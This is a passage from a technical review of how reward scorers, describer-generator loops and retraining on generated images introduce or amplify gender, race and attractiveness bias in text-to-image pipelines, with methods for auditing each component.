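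To measure sexualised depiction, the researchers prompted for full-body photos of women and men doing ordinary things, such as holding a book or eating pizza. Optimising for PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The classifier may flag women more readily than men in similar clothes, which would exaggerate the difference. But the researchers also measured the fraction of the visible person that was bare skin, excluding the face, and it rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Together, these measures make it likely that PickScore favours revealing images more strongly when they show women than when they show men.

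As a control, the audit included a score that was not learned from people and depended only on the amount of fine detail in the image. If optimisation alone made pictures more sexualised, optimising for this score should do so too. However, the main text describes the control as rewarding fine detail, while the formula in the appendix rewards its absence, and the text gives no figures for the result. The comparison between scorers is more informative, because the optimisation method was the same for all of them, and PickScore raised both measures most.

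### Changes in perceived race

A second experiment tested whether optimisation changes who is in the picture when the prompt names only an occupation. The generators rarely produce, say, an Asian female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor", so the researchers searched for starting noise that would produce such pictures, covering 15 occupations, four races and two genders. They then optimised that noise for each scorer and compared the person's perceived race before and after.

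Optimising for HPS turned 89.2 per cent of the non-White people White, compared with 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP. White people nearly always stayed White. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39 per cent of the women into men, and optimising for CLIP turned more than 26 per cent.

Lowering the score instead of raising it gave good evidence that the scorers' preferences caused much of these shifts. The researchers had searched for unusual starting noise that overrides the generator's defaults, so almost any change to it might bring back the default White doctor. If that were the only cause, the return to the default should have happened whether the score was raised or lowered. But when the researchers lowered it, non-White people mostly kept their perceived race, and with HPS and ImageReward some others became Black.

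The exact percentages are less certain, because CLIP had several roles. One version guided the search for starting noise, and another labelled the results by comparing them with photographs of people who had stated their race and gender. CLIP was also one of the scorers and the basis of others. The search may have found pictures that only CLIP would place near "Black female doctor", and the optimisation may have changed lighting or style in ways that altered CLIP's label more than the person's appearance. As an earlier section explained, such circular labelling can create or hide a change. Labelling a few hundred pairs of pictures by hand would show how much of the 89.2 per cent is real.

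Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N selection with these scorers also applies a demographic filter. That is likely, but they didn't test selection. One hundred rounds of optimisation can change a picture far more than choosing the best of four, so an auditor shouldn't expect shifts of 89 per cent from selection.

### Scores for matched images

The same audit scored sets of images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. This avoids the problem with CLIP's labels, because each dataset records the race or gender shown in each image. The matches aren't perfect, because some images in a set also differ in earrings, facial hair or small parts of the background.

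Occupations produced the largest gender gaps, making up on average 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the biggest differences. Scorers tended to rate male faces higher for jobs that US labour statistics show to be mostly male, and female faces higher for jobs that are mostly female. However, they also rated male faces higher for many mostly female jobs, but didn't rate female faces higher for mostly male ones. Abdel Magid and colleagues show the correlation with the labour statistics in a chart but give no coefficient in the text, so its strength is hard to compare with other results.

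The gaps were smaller when the pictures included a uniform or workplace. Cropped faces are convenient for auditors to test, but they leave out most of this context, so a test on faces alone may overstate the scorer's bias on complete pictures of doctors at work.

HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest across datasets, even for prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked images of White people highest for positive words and much lower for negative ones. An auditor who tested VQAScore only with positive prompts would see what looks like a general preference for White people, but the scorer may instead have learned to link them with good qualities.

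### Attractive faces

People who rank images for a preference dataset may reward something other than quality. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested this in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They recruited 51 people and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four and then rated how attractive each face was. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs.

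The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which should have been of similar technical quality. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when told to judge fidelity. This tendency was stronger when they were told to rank by aesthetic preference. Because they rated attractiveness after ranking the images, some participants may have called a face attractive to be consistent with having ranked it highly.

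The researchers then simulated a leaderboard with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. They matched AI faces that participants found attractive against real faces they found less attractive. The AI faces finished 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, equivalent to winning 52 per cent.

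The difference in average attractiveness was 34 points on a 100-point scale in the first simulation and 10 in the second, so the two aren't symmetrical. The researchers also chose the faces for each side, so the 124 points show that a leaderboard can be vulnerable but don't measure the error in any existing one.

Scorers trained on such rankings seem to learn the same preference. Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, which gave 16,000 images. The correlations between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score were:

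| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Attractiveness was the strongest of the 40 correlations for every scorer in the table except ImageReward. It wasn't among the top five for CLIP or LAION Aesthetic, which weren't trained on preference comparisons. Several of the scorers in the table started as CLIP, so the preference training probably added most of the bias. ImageReward's correlation may be lower because its annotators' instructions stressed fit and fidelity more than taste.

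The edits may also have changed other things, such as apparent age or image quality. On real photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in two separate datasets, so attractiveness accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in those scores. That is a smaller share than for the edited images, but it is harder to attribute to the editing.

Optimising for HPSv2.1 with ReNO could even override the prompt. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α first generated faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 optimisation steps, the average was 0.87, and HPSv2.1 scored these faces higher than the first ones although they no longer matched the prompt.

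Optimisation also changed 61 of 300 PixArt-α faces from men to women and only 3 from women to men, according to a classifier trained on FairFace's data. Nearly all the faces whose age group changed became younger. Fine-tuning a separate face generator on PickScore had similar effects and often turned non-White faces White. The classifier wasn't CLIP, so these results give some independent support to the finding by Abdel Magid and colleagues.

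The shift towards women is the opposite of their results for ImageReward and CLIP, which turned women into men, but the scorers and prompts differed. A scorer could give higher scores to young, attractive women in portraits and to men as doctors or pilots. An auditor who tested only one of these kinds of prompt could get the direction of the bias wrong for the other.

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the preference from the scores. They replaced each score $S$ with

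$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

where $A$ is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They chose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to make the new score as independent of attractiveness as possible without changing it much. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, every correlation ended at 0.11 or below.

The correction needed only 1,000 images from each generator for calibration. But the researchers measured only its effect on scores, not whether pipelines that use the corrected scores draw different people. It also depends on a model that predicts attractiveness, and that model can have its own racial and gender biases. Clearer instructions for annotators would address the problem earlier, though the user study suggests they would only reduce it.

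### From preference data to video

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) followed gender bias from people's choices to the scorers trained on them, and then to a video generator fine-tuned with those scorers. Its prompts covered 42 activities, such as baking and fishing, and didn't state the person's gender.

The data itself showed only weak signs of bias. When annotators for the dataset HPDv2 chose between a picture of a man and one of a woman, they chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In the other dataset, Pick-a-Pic, users chose the woman more often for 11 of 18 activities. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time for HPDv2 and about half the time for Pick-a-Pic.

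The scorers differed more clearly. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, and scored them against prompts that left out the gender. They then fine-tuned copies of the same video generator on three of the scorers. A positive gap in the table means that men scored higher, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts the published bias scores into shares of men:

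| Scorer | Gap between men and women | Men in the videos after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

All three scorers started from CLIP, which had a gap of −0.07, so training on HPDv2 seems to have created nearly all of HPSv2.0's preference for men. The scorer's next version slightly favored women, so an audit has to record the exact version.

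The direction of each gap matches the change in the videos, but a larger gap doesn't reliably mean a larger change. A lean of only 0.10 towards women lowered the share of men by 29 points. Cai and colleagues also built two scorers using 2.94 million pairs of pictures, with the man always winning for one scorer and the woman always winning for the other. The scorer that preferred women had a gap of −0.74 but lowered the share of men only to 65 per cent, a smaller drop than HPSv2.1 caused. The scorer that preferred men raised their share to 98 per cent. Together, these results show that changing the preferred gender in the data can change the videos.

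A scorer's effect can also depend on what else is used in training. T2V-Turbo-V1, an existing video generator, was fine-tuned on HPSv2.1 together with two other models that compare video with text. It drew men 92 per cent of the time, up from 88 per cent for the generator it started from. Fine-tuning on HPSv2.1 alone had made a closely related generator draw women much more often.

The results for ethnicity need more caution. The paper defines each group's score as its share minus one seventh, which can't fall below −0.14, but it reports scores as low as −0.43. The scores are consistent if the baseline was instead one divided by the number of groups that appeared. On that reading, White people made up 89 per cent of the people before fine-tuning on HPSv2.1 and 93 per cent after, and the number of groups that appeared fell from four to two. The paper describes this as a partial improvement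 in balance because the White group's score fell, but the score would have fallen only because the baseline rose from one quarter to one half.

The racial bias measured in the scorers also differs between studies. Cai and colleagues found that both versions of HPS placed White people slightly below an even share, while Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest. The two studies used different images and prompts, and may have used different versions of HPS. Published results for a scorer therefore can't replace testing it on images from the pipeline being audited.

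### How to test a scorer

If the pipeline has a prompt rewriter, the auditor first checks whether the scorer receives the original prompt or the rewritten one, because the test has to use the text the scorer receives.

Next, the auditor makes matched images. For each scene, they generate a picture of a doctor, edit it to change only the person's perceived gender or race, and score every version against the prompt the pipeline would use. Half the originals should show women and half men, so that damage from editing doesn't affect only one group. People then check that the versions are equally good. Raters tend to favour attractive faces, so specific questions, such as whether the stethoscope is visible and the hands look right, are better than asking which picture is best.

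Three comparisons follow:

1. **Means.** Calculate the difference in score within each matched pair and average the differences, separately for each occupation. If the differences have a standard deviation equal to that of the scores, 400 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.1 standard deviations.
2. **Variances.** Compare the spread of scores in each group. With 400 images per group, the test can usually detect a standard deviation that is 20 per cent larger in one group.
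3. **Winners.** Generate ordinary batches without editing, at the $N$ that the product uses, and compare the share of each group among the winners with its share among all the candidates.

The last comparison is the most important for Best-of-N selection, because it includes everything that affects who wins, such as which candidates compete with each other. Its result also depends heavily on $N$. Suppose a scorer favours men by 0.6 standard deviations, as HPSv2.0 does, and the generator is equally likely to draw a man or a woman. If the scores are normally distributed, men win about 58 per cent of batches of two, 65 per cent of batches of four and 75 per cent of batches of sixteen.

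Suppose that 30 per cent of the doctors in 400 batches of four images are women. If the scorer ignored gender and everything related to it, about 30 per cent of the winners would be women, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. A result of 22 per cent would show that selection lowers the share of women, but not that the scorer is unfair, since the images of women could be worse. The matched images help to tell these cases apart. Batches with only one gender can't be used to measure how the scorer chooses between genders, so auditing a very skewed generator takes many more batches.

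If developers use the scorer to steer or fine-tune the generator, the auditor compares images generated from the same seeds before and after this step, using a labeller unrelated to the scorer. Reversing the reward, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did, helps show whether the scorer's ratings caused the change. Some prompts should name a less common group, because a scorer can also lead the generator to produce images that don't match the prompt.

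To rank generators, the auditor can average each generator's scores separately for pictures of men and of women, then give the two averages equal weight. Drawing more of the group that the scorer scores higher then doesn't raise a generator's result. Based on the CLIPScore figures for nurses, a generator that drew 90 per cent women would score 0.024 higher on the ordinary average than an otherwise identical one that drew equal numbers of women and men. Equal weighting would remove that difference. The method needs enough pictures of both groups, so it can't score a generator that draws no male nurses.

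## Testing the whole chain, including loops

After testing each component, an auditor still has to test the whole pipeline. In this end-to-end test, the auditor counts how often each group appears at the start, after every hand-over between components, and at the end. The first count uses the rewritten prompts if users type prompts, or the photographs if users upload them, for example to get new versions.

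A component that passes on text needs an extra column in the count, because text can leave gender out. In this invented example, a describer puts photographs of mechanics into words, a generator draws new pictures from the descriptions, and a scorer selects some of them:

| Stage | Women | Men | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed photographs | 50% | 50% | – |
| Descriptions | 10% | 10% | 80% |
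| Generated pictures | 26% | 74% | – |
| Selected pictures | 22% | 78% | – |

The descriptions mention women and men equally often, but most don't specify a gender, and for those the generator draws a woman only 20 per cent of the time. An auditor who checked only the text would miss this bias.

The auditor also has to record which seed each picture came from, because the totals would stay at 50 per cent even if every woman turned into a man and every man into a woman.

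### Why a loop forgets where it started

Suppose that in a loop of a describer and a generator, a fraction $k$ of the descriptions preserve the person's gender, and that for the rest the generator draws women at its default rate $d$. If $s_t$ is the share of women after $t$ rounds, then

$$s_{t+1} = k\,s_t + (1-k)\,d \qquad\text{and so}\qquad s_t = d + k^t\,(s_0-d)$$

Without the scorer, $k$ and $d$ are both 0.2 for the mechanics, and the share of women falls from 50 per cent to 26, 21 and then 20 per cent. If all the seeds had shown women, the share would have fallen to 36, 23 and then 21 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the seeds had shown women, it would have risen towards 20 per cent. The same loop can therefore seem to amplify or correct a bias, depending on the seeds.

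This return to the default differs from compounding, which requires a second biased component. If the describer tended to write "he" when a mechanic's gender was unclear, the share of women would fall below the generator's own 20 per cent. An auditor can check for compounding by comparing the share of women at the end of the loop with the share the generator produces from descriptions that state no gender.

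### A loop of Stable Diffusion and LLaVA

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured such a loop on a large scale. LLaVA, instructed to focus only on the person's activity or emotion, described each seed image in at most 50 to 60 words, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated a new image from the description.

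The seeds came from two datasets. PHASE contains everyday photographs from the web, and RAF-DB contains about 15,000 close-up faces, each labelled with an emotion. The main shifts after one round were:

| Seed images | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Women | 22.8% | 66.2% |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | Young people | 33.1% | 85.8% |
| Sports (PHASE) | Women | 9% | 20% |
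| Happy people (PHASE) | Women | 50% | 77% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Women | 59.1% | 92.0% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Asian people | 16.4% | 0.65% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Black people | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | People aged 40 or over | 25.0% | 7.9% |

The whole-number percentages come from counts in the paper's accuracy results. The paper's text gives the RAF-DB figures for happy women under both datasets, which seems to be a mistake.

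The formula describes the likely mechanism. Most descriptions used words such as "person" or "they", and few mentioned age or ethnicity, so the generator had to fill in gender, age and ethnicity itself. The instruction to ignore everything except the activity or emotion probably led to more of these omissions. The captioner that Luccioni and colleagues used mentioned gender almost every time, so it would have preserved much more of the gender information.

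### Whether the labels explain the shift

The comparison is flawed because the labels before and after the loop came from different sources. The seed images kept their dataset labels, which in PHASE record how annotators perceived the person. LLaVA labelled the generated images, and the paper reports no manual check of those labels. A difference in error rates between the two sources could by itself produce an apparent shift.

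Labelling errors are very unlikely to explain the largest shifts. LLaVA would have to label at least 56 per cent of the men as women for labelling errors alone to produce the result for dance and music. For the happy faces in RAF-DB, it would have to miss 96 per cent of the Asian people. But for sports, mistaking about 12 per cent of men for women would explain the whole rise. Running LLaVA on the seed images as well would have shown how much of each shift was due to the labels.

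### Compounding or a return to the default

For each category, Dogan and colleagues also give Cohen's kappa, which measures how well each generated picture's label agrees with its seed's. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the happy faces from RAF-DB, kappa for ethnicity was −0.02, so the seed's ethnicity had essentially no influence on the generated person's.

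Gender lasted a little longer. The published shares and kappas are enough to work out roughly how often each kind of seed led to a picture of a woman, and from that the values of $k$ and $d$:

| Seed images | Women, if the seed showed a woman | Women, if the seed showed a man | Gender preserved ($k$) | Implied default ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance and music (PHASE) | 85% | 61% | 24% | 80% |
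| Sports (PHASE) | 56% | 16% | 40% | 27% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | 95% | 87% | 8% | 95% |

These estimates include LLaVA's labelling errors and assume that descriptions preserve gender equally often for women and men. They fit well with a return to the generator's default. Sports is the most informative case because the share of women rose, probably because the seeds were even more male than that default. A loop that simply strengthened stereotypes would have lowered the share.

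The total number of sportswomen rose even though, according to these estimates, 44 per cent of the seeds that showed a woman led to a picture of a man. It rose only because the seeds showed about ten times as many men as women, and 16 per cent of the seeds that showed a man led to a picture of a woman. If users upload photographs of themselves, the auditor should report both rates, because a higher total doesn't help a woman whose photograph comes back as a man.

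Dogan and colleagues ran only one round per seed because consecutive descriptions and pictures were already very similar. But two pictures of people dancing can be similar even if one shows a man and the other a woman. If the rates above stayed the same, the share of women in dance and music would rise from 66 to 77 per cent in a second round, then level off at about 80 per cent.

None of this rules out compounding, because the paper doesn't test the generator alone on a large scale. A small run started from prompts such as "a person feeling happy" and went through five rounds for each of seven emotions. The people in those pictures were mostly female, young and white, which supports the idea of a default, but 35 pictures are too few to measure it.

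The default also depends on the generator and the wording. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a smaller model from the same family, and found that only 17.2 per cent of its portraits of "a person" showed women. Negative emotions shifted those faces towards men, whereas the share of women among angry faces in the RAF-DB loop rose from about 34 to 84 per cent. Model size or LLaVA's longer descriptions could explain the difference. For the same portrait prompt, SANA drew 95.1 per cent women and Qwen-Image 12.7 per cent, so replacing the generator could well reverse the drift. An auditor therefore has to measure the default with the pipeline's own generator and the kind of descriptions it receives.

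Dogan and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's reliance on irrelevant parts of the picture, such as hair, may contribute to the drift. They measured how strongly each region influenced LLaVA's choice of an activity or emotion. For PHASE, the hair, face, body and background each accounted for 22 to 28 per cent of the total influence on average. An even split would be 25 per cent each, so these averages give little evidence that LLaVA relied on hair in particular.

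### Recognition accuracy for women and men

The loop also changed how often LLaVA recognised the activity or emotion. Dogan and colleagues asked it to choose from a list, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the label of the seed:

| Category | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (PHASE) | 70.7% | 84.1% | 66.7% | 75.7% |
| Happiness (PHASE) | 76.6% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 81.2% |
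| Happiness (RAF-DB) | 82.7% | 46.8% | 84.7% | 53.4% |
| Anger (PHASE) | 39.6% | 37.9% | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Anger (RAF-DB) | 67.8% | 71.0% | 60.9% | 63.6% |

For sports, accuracy rose for both groups, but the gap between them grew from 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points. The paper cites this as evidence that better performance can come with less fairness. However, its statistical model tests whether accuracy differs by gender and by stage, not whether the gap changed. By a rough calculation, the 4.4-point increase has a margin of error of about 6 points. The increase in the gap for happy faces in RAF-DB is also within its margin of error. The only clear change is for happy people in PHASE, where the gap in favour of women narrowed from 11.0 to 4.9 points.

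It is also unclear which model causes a wrong answer after the loop. When LLaVA does not identify a generated face as happy, it may have misread the face, or the generator may not have produced a happy one. People would have to look at the pictures to tell which. The men in the "after" column also differ from the men in the "before" column, since some of their seeds showed women.

### Telephone games

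Other researchers have run image loops for many more rounds. They tracked objects and scenes instead of demographics, but their results help explain what descriptions leave out.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, gave pairs of everyday things, such as a cow and a can of cola, to GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, and played three games of five rounds with each pair. In 246 of the 400 pairs, one or both things disappeared at some point. Even when the prompt named only one thing, it had disappeared or changed by the end in 26.4 per cent of cases.

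The losses happened even though the describer was instructed to include every detail, so longer descriptions don't fully solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues argue that both description and generation favour familiar combinations. When a picture contained a cow and a doughnut, the describer might label the cow a pig, and the generator could then replace another object with one that was more common in that setting in its training data.

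An auditor could use the same method to compare "a woman repairing a car" with "a man repairing a car" by measuring the fraction of rounds in which both the person's gender and the activity are still present. Zhao and colleagues looked for the objects in the descriptions, but the auditor would have to check gender in the pictures, because a description may leave it out even when it hasn't changed.

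In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, using Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA. They deliberately varied the starting prompts, but the loops ended in a small set of stock scenes, including lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and grand interiors. The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, though the exact number matters little because their sorting method would have divided any collection into groups. The pictures still look strikingly alike.

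One loop began with a prime minister reading strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious room. Demographic shares miss this kind of change because they cover only pictures that still contain a person. An audit of a long loop should therefore also report how many pictures contain a person, separately for each group in the seeds. The shares among the remaining pictures could look balanced even if people disappeared more often from loops seeded with older women than from loops seeded with young men.

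Hintze and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which participants pass on a story or drawing from memory and its content drifts towards what they already expect. Their loops could also drift, because each description was limited to 50 words. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) points out that a caption always contains less detail than the picture, while the generator keeps adding details that fit the caption. One loop that began with "a happy day" produced a picture of a wedding and ended with an ordinary walk in a garden, and every picture still matched the original words.

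To see which model mattered more, Hintze and colleagues combined four generators with four describers. The describer accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the text changed from one round to the next, and the generator for 0.2 per cent. The generator's default can still be important, because the study measured changes in the descriptions, which the describer writes, rather than who appeared in the pictures. Most of the variation also had nothing to do with the choice of either model, so an auditor can't use these figures to work out which component caused a demographic shift.

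### When generated images become training data

A slower loop forms when people post generated pictures online and developers train new models on them. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, simulated one round of this loop. They used Stable Diffusion to generate new pictures from the captions of two image collections, COCO and CC3M. They then replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the real pictures with generated ones and trained new vision-language models on each resulting dataset.

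Some measures of bias rose as the share of generated pictures in the training data grew. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, showed a wider gap between age groups in how well it found the picture that matched a caption. Skin-tone bias also rose in ClipCap, a captioning model. The researchers removed the words that state a person's skin tone, then measured how much better a classifier could guess it from ClipCap's captions than from human ones. The difference grew from 1.1 with only real pictures to 3.1 with only generated ones. A second captioning model, trained on the same mixtures, scored 2.2 in both cases.

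Other biases fell or stayed the same. In the matching test on CC3M, the gap between women and men shrank and the gap between lighter and darker skin hardly changed. About half of the OpenCLIP results and the gender bias in the captions went up and down without a clear trend.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the real pictures were already very skewed, so generated ones with a similar skew added little. In the part of CC3M used for testing, 3,166 people had lighter skin and 318 had darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurred faces in groups, which may have kept the new models from learning much about gender. If blurring did lower the gender bias, the benefit may disappear with newer generators that draw faces well. The experiment was also small by current standards. It used fewer than 3 million pictures to train OpenCLIP, while the original CLIP was trained on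 400 million.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, fine-tuned an early version of Stable Diffusion on its own pictures for ten generations, using captions without gendered words. They then generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations. The share of women generally rose, including in occupations where the original model's pictures already depicted mostly women.

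The researchers noticed that colours had become more saturated over the generations, and suspected that the model associated strong colours with women. When they reduced the pictures' saturation after each generation, the gender balance moved back towards its original level for most occupations. This suggests that a property unrelated to people can cause demographic drift. But the study doesn't rule out that stronger colours also led the gender classifier to label more people as women.

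Hu and colleagues added a second model to the retraining, a describer that wrote new captions for the generated pictures before each round. Picture quality declined more slowly when the describer stayed fixed, but faster when they trained it on the generated data too. They didn't report gender shares for these versions, so it is unclear whether a fixed describer also limits demographic drift. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025), a theoretical study, likewise finds that text and image models trained on each other's output can speed up each other's decline, and that outside intervention can stabilise them.

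*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed three generations of text from a small Google model and found that gender bias moved towards a similar level wherever it started, much as image loops return to a default. Developers who retrain on generated pictures can't rely on every automatic score to detect such shifts. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the CLIP score for fit to the caption rose over the generations while the share of women in the images also grew. Developers therefore need to measure demographic shares after every round of training.

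## Finding which component caused the bias

Counting women and men after each stage shows where their shares change, but the component at that point may not be the cause. If a scorer picks few women from a balanced batch, it may score images of men higher, or the generator may have drawn the women badly. The scorer caused the imbalance if a different scorer would have selected more women with everything else unchanged. An auditor can test this directly by changing the scorer. Comparing bias scores from different stages takes less work but is much less reliable.

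### Subtracting and dividing bias scores

Diffusion bias and bias amplification, the two metrics by Mandal and colleagues mentioned at the start, compare scores in this way. They use four versions of the association score, with positive values for a lean towards men:

- $II$ compares generated pictures of the concept with generated pictures of men and women.
- $IT$ compares generated pictures of the concept with gendered words such as "he" and "she".
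- $IP$ compares the concept's prompt with the generated pictures of men and women.
- $TT$ compares the concept's prompt with the gendered words.

Diffusion bias $\delta$ and bias amplification $\alpha$ are then

$$\delta=\big|\,|II|-|TT|\,\big|\qquad\qquad\alpha=\left|\frac{IP+IT}{2\,TT}\right|$$

Mandal and colleagues treat $TT$ as the encoder's bias and $II$ as the bias of the generated pictures, so $\delta$ should measure the generator's contribution. But $\delta$ is the absolute value of the difference, so a generator that reduces a bias from 0.05 to 0.01 gets the same 0.04 as one that increases it from 0.01 to 0.05. Half of the ratio's numerator, $IP$, doesn't involve the pictures of the concept, so it can't show what the generator did with that prompt.

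The researchers generated 20 pictures for each of 28 concepts with both generators:

| Measure | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion bias, average | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Amplification, average | 5.74 | 6.47 |
| Amplification, male-stereotyped concepts | 1.47 | 3.15 |
| Amplification, female-stereotyped concepts | 10.0 | 11.25 |
| Amplification, gymnastics | 26.06 | 26.02 |
| Amplification, badminton | 1.16 | 1.19 |

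The 3.15 must be a mistake, because the highest of the 14 values behind it is 2.87. Their average is about 1.7.

Mandal and colleagues conclude that both generators amplify bias, especially for female-stereotyped concepts, and that Stable Diffusion 2 is the more biased of the two. The first conclusion depends heavily on the ratio's denominator, the text score. Based on the rounded published figures, DALL-E 2's $IP$ and $IT$ add up to roughly 0.04 towards men for doctors and about the same amount towards women for nurses. Yet the ratio is 1.3 for doctors and 5.48 for nurses, mainly because the text score is about 0.015 for doctors and only 0.003 for nurses.

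The text score for gymnastics is probably about 0.0002. If it were 0.0004, the ratio would fall from 26 to 13 without any change in the pictures. The 22-fold difference between gymnastics and badminton is therefore very weak evidence of how DALL-E 2 draws either sport.

Small denominators may also be more common for female-stereotyped concepts. CLIP placed most of the twelve occupations compared earlier, including librarians, slightly closer to men. If it does this for concepts in general, the shift toward men will partly cancel a female stereotype and leave a text score near zero.

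The comparison between generators avoids this problem because both ratios for a concept have the same denominator. Stable Diffusion 2 has the higher ratio for about six concepts in ten. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the evidence that Stable Diffusion 2 is more biased is weak.

### Whether the stages share a scale

Subtracting $TT$ from $II$ assumes that a gap of 0.02 between texts means the same as a gap of 0.02 between pictures. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this by arguing that similarities within one medium are unreliable. CLIP's training compares pictures only with texts, so two captions equally close to a picture can still be near each other or far apart.

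Herzog and Wang (2026) disagree in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*. They point out that a picture has to fit many texts at once, and its similarities to enough of them determine its position completely. They also found the supposed symptoms of misalignment in models whose training compared pictures with pictures. Their algebra is a good argument that similarities between pictures aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't put them on the same scale as similarities between texts, so the subtraction is doubtful whichever side is right.

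A comparison by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, shows how much the scale can matter. They took captions that mentioned a "person", made versions with "woman" and "man", and generated all three from the same seed. They then measured how much closer the neutral version was to the male version than to the female one:

| Gap in cosine similarity | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
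|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| After denoising | 0.028 | 0.023 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives an amplification of 1.3 for the older generator and about 12 for the newer one, although their final gaps are similar. The main difference is the encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses OpenCLIP, which placed all three versions of a caption very close together, with cosine similarities of about 0.98.

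Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the text embedding, because the neutral version is closer to the male one than to the female one at every stage. But as with the earlier correlations, the generator could have learned the same bias separately.

Mandal and colleagues measured every stage with CLIP, reasoning that it adds no outside bias because both generators use it. But they averaged several of OpenAI's published CLIP models, while Stable Diffusion 2 uses a different encoder, OpenCLIP. Their earlier paper, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), *Multimodal Composite Association Score*, simply assumes that the embeddings would be similar. CLIP's own associations can also produce a positive $II$ for a balanced set of doctors, and the formula would count this as the generator's bias.

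### Changing one component at a time

A more reliable method is to run the pipeline twice, with the same prompts and seeds, and change one component between the runs. The auditor can switch the component off, replace it, or neutralise it, which means keeping it but removing the suspected bias. Removing SANA's system prompt and reversing a scorer's reward were both experiments of this kind. The best neutral version depends on the component:

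| Component | Neutral version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriter | The user's own prompt | Also removes harmless detail |
| Text encoder | The embedding without its gender direction | The generator never saw such embeddings in training |
| Scorer | A random choice among the same candidates | Also removes any legitimate selection for quality |
| Safety filter | All pictures kept | Needs access to the blocked pictures |
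| Describer | Descriptions written by people | People also leave things out |

The gender direction is the difference between the embeddings of otherwise identical texts about women and men. The auditor subtracts the part of the prompt's embedding that lies along this direction.

The scorer is the easiest component to test, because the earlier comparison of the winners with all the candidates already shows the effect of replacing it with a random choice. The generator is the hardest, because the pipeline has no output without it. The auditor can only replace it with another generator, which will differ in much more than its bias.

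Testing one component requires keeping everything else fixed, including settings that seem purely technical. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) generated portraits of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and varied only the number of denoising steps, from 6 to 250. The share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent and tended to rise with the number of steps.

The samples were large enough to rule out chance, but LLaVA labelled the people and may make different errors on the rougher pictures generated in few steps. Even so, an auditor who changed both the encoder and the number of steps couldn't attribute a difference of a few points to the encoder. Roos and colleagues acknowledge that they often varied one setting at a time and so may have missed interactions between settings. An audit that replaces one component at a time may likewise miss interactions between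 components.

### An example with two components

Suppose a pipeline for pictures of doctors has a biased encoder and a biased scorer, and the auditor has a neutral version of each. Running all four combinations gives these invented shares of women:

| | Neutral scorer | Biased scorer |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral encoder** | 48% | 42% |
| **Biased encoder** | 40% | 27% |

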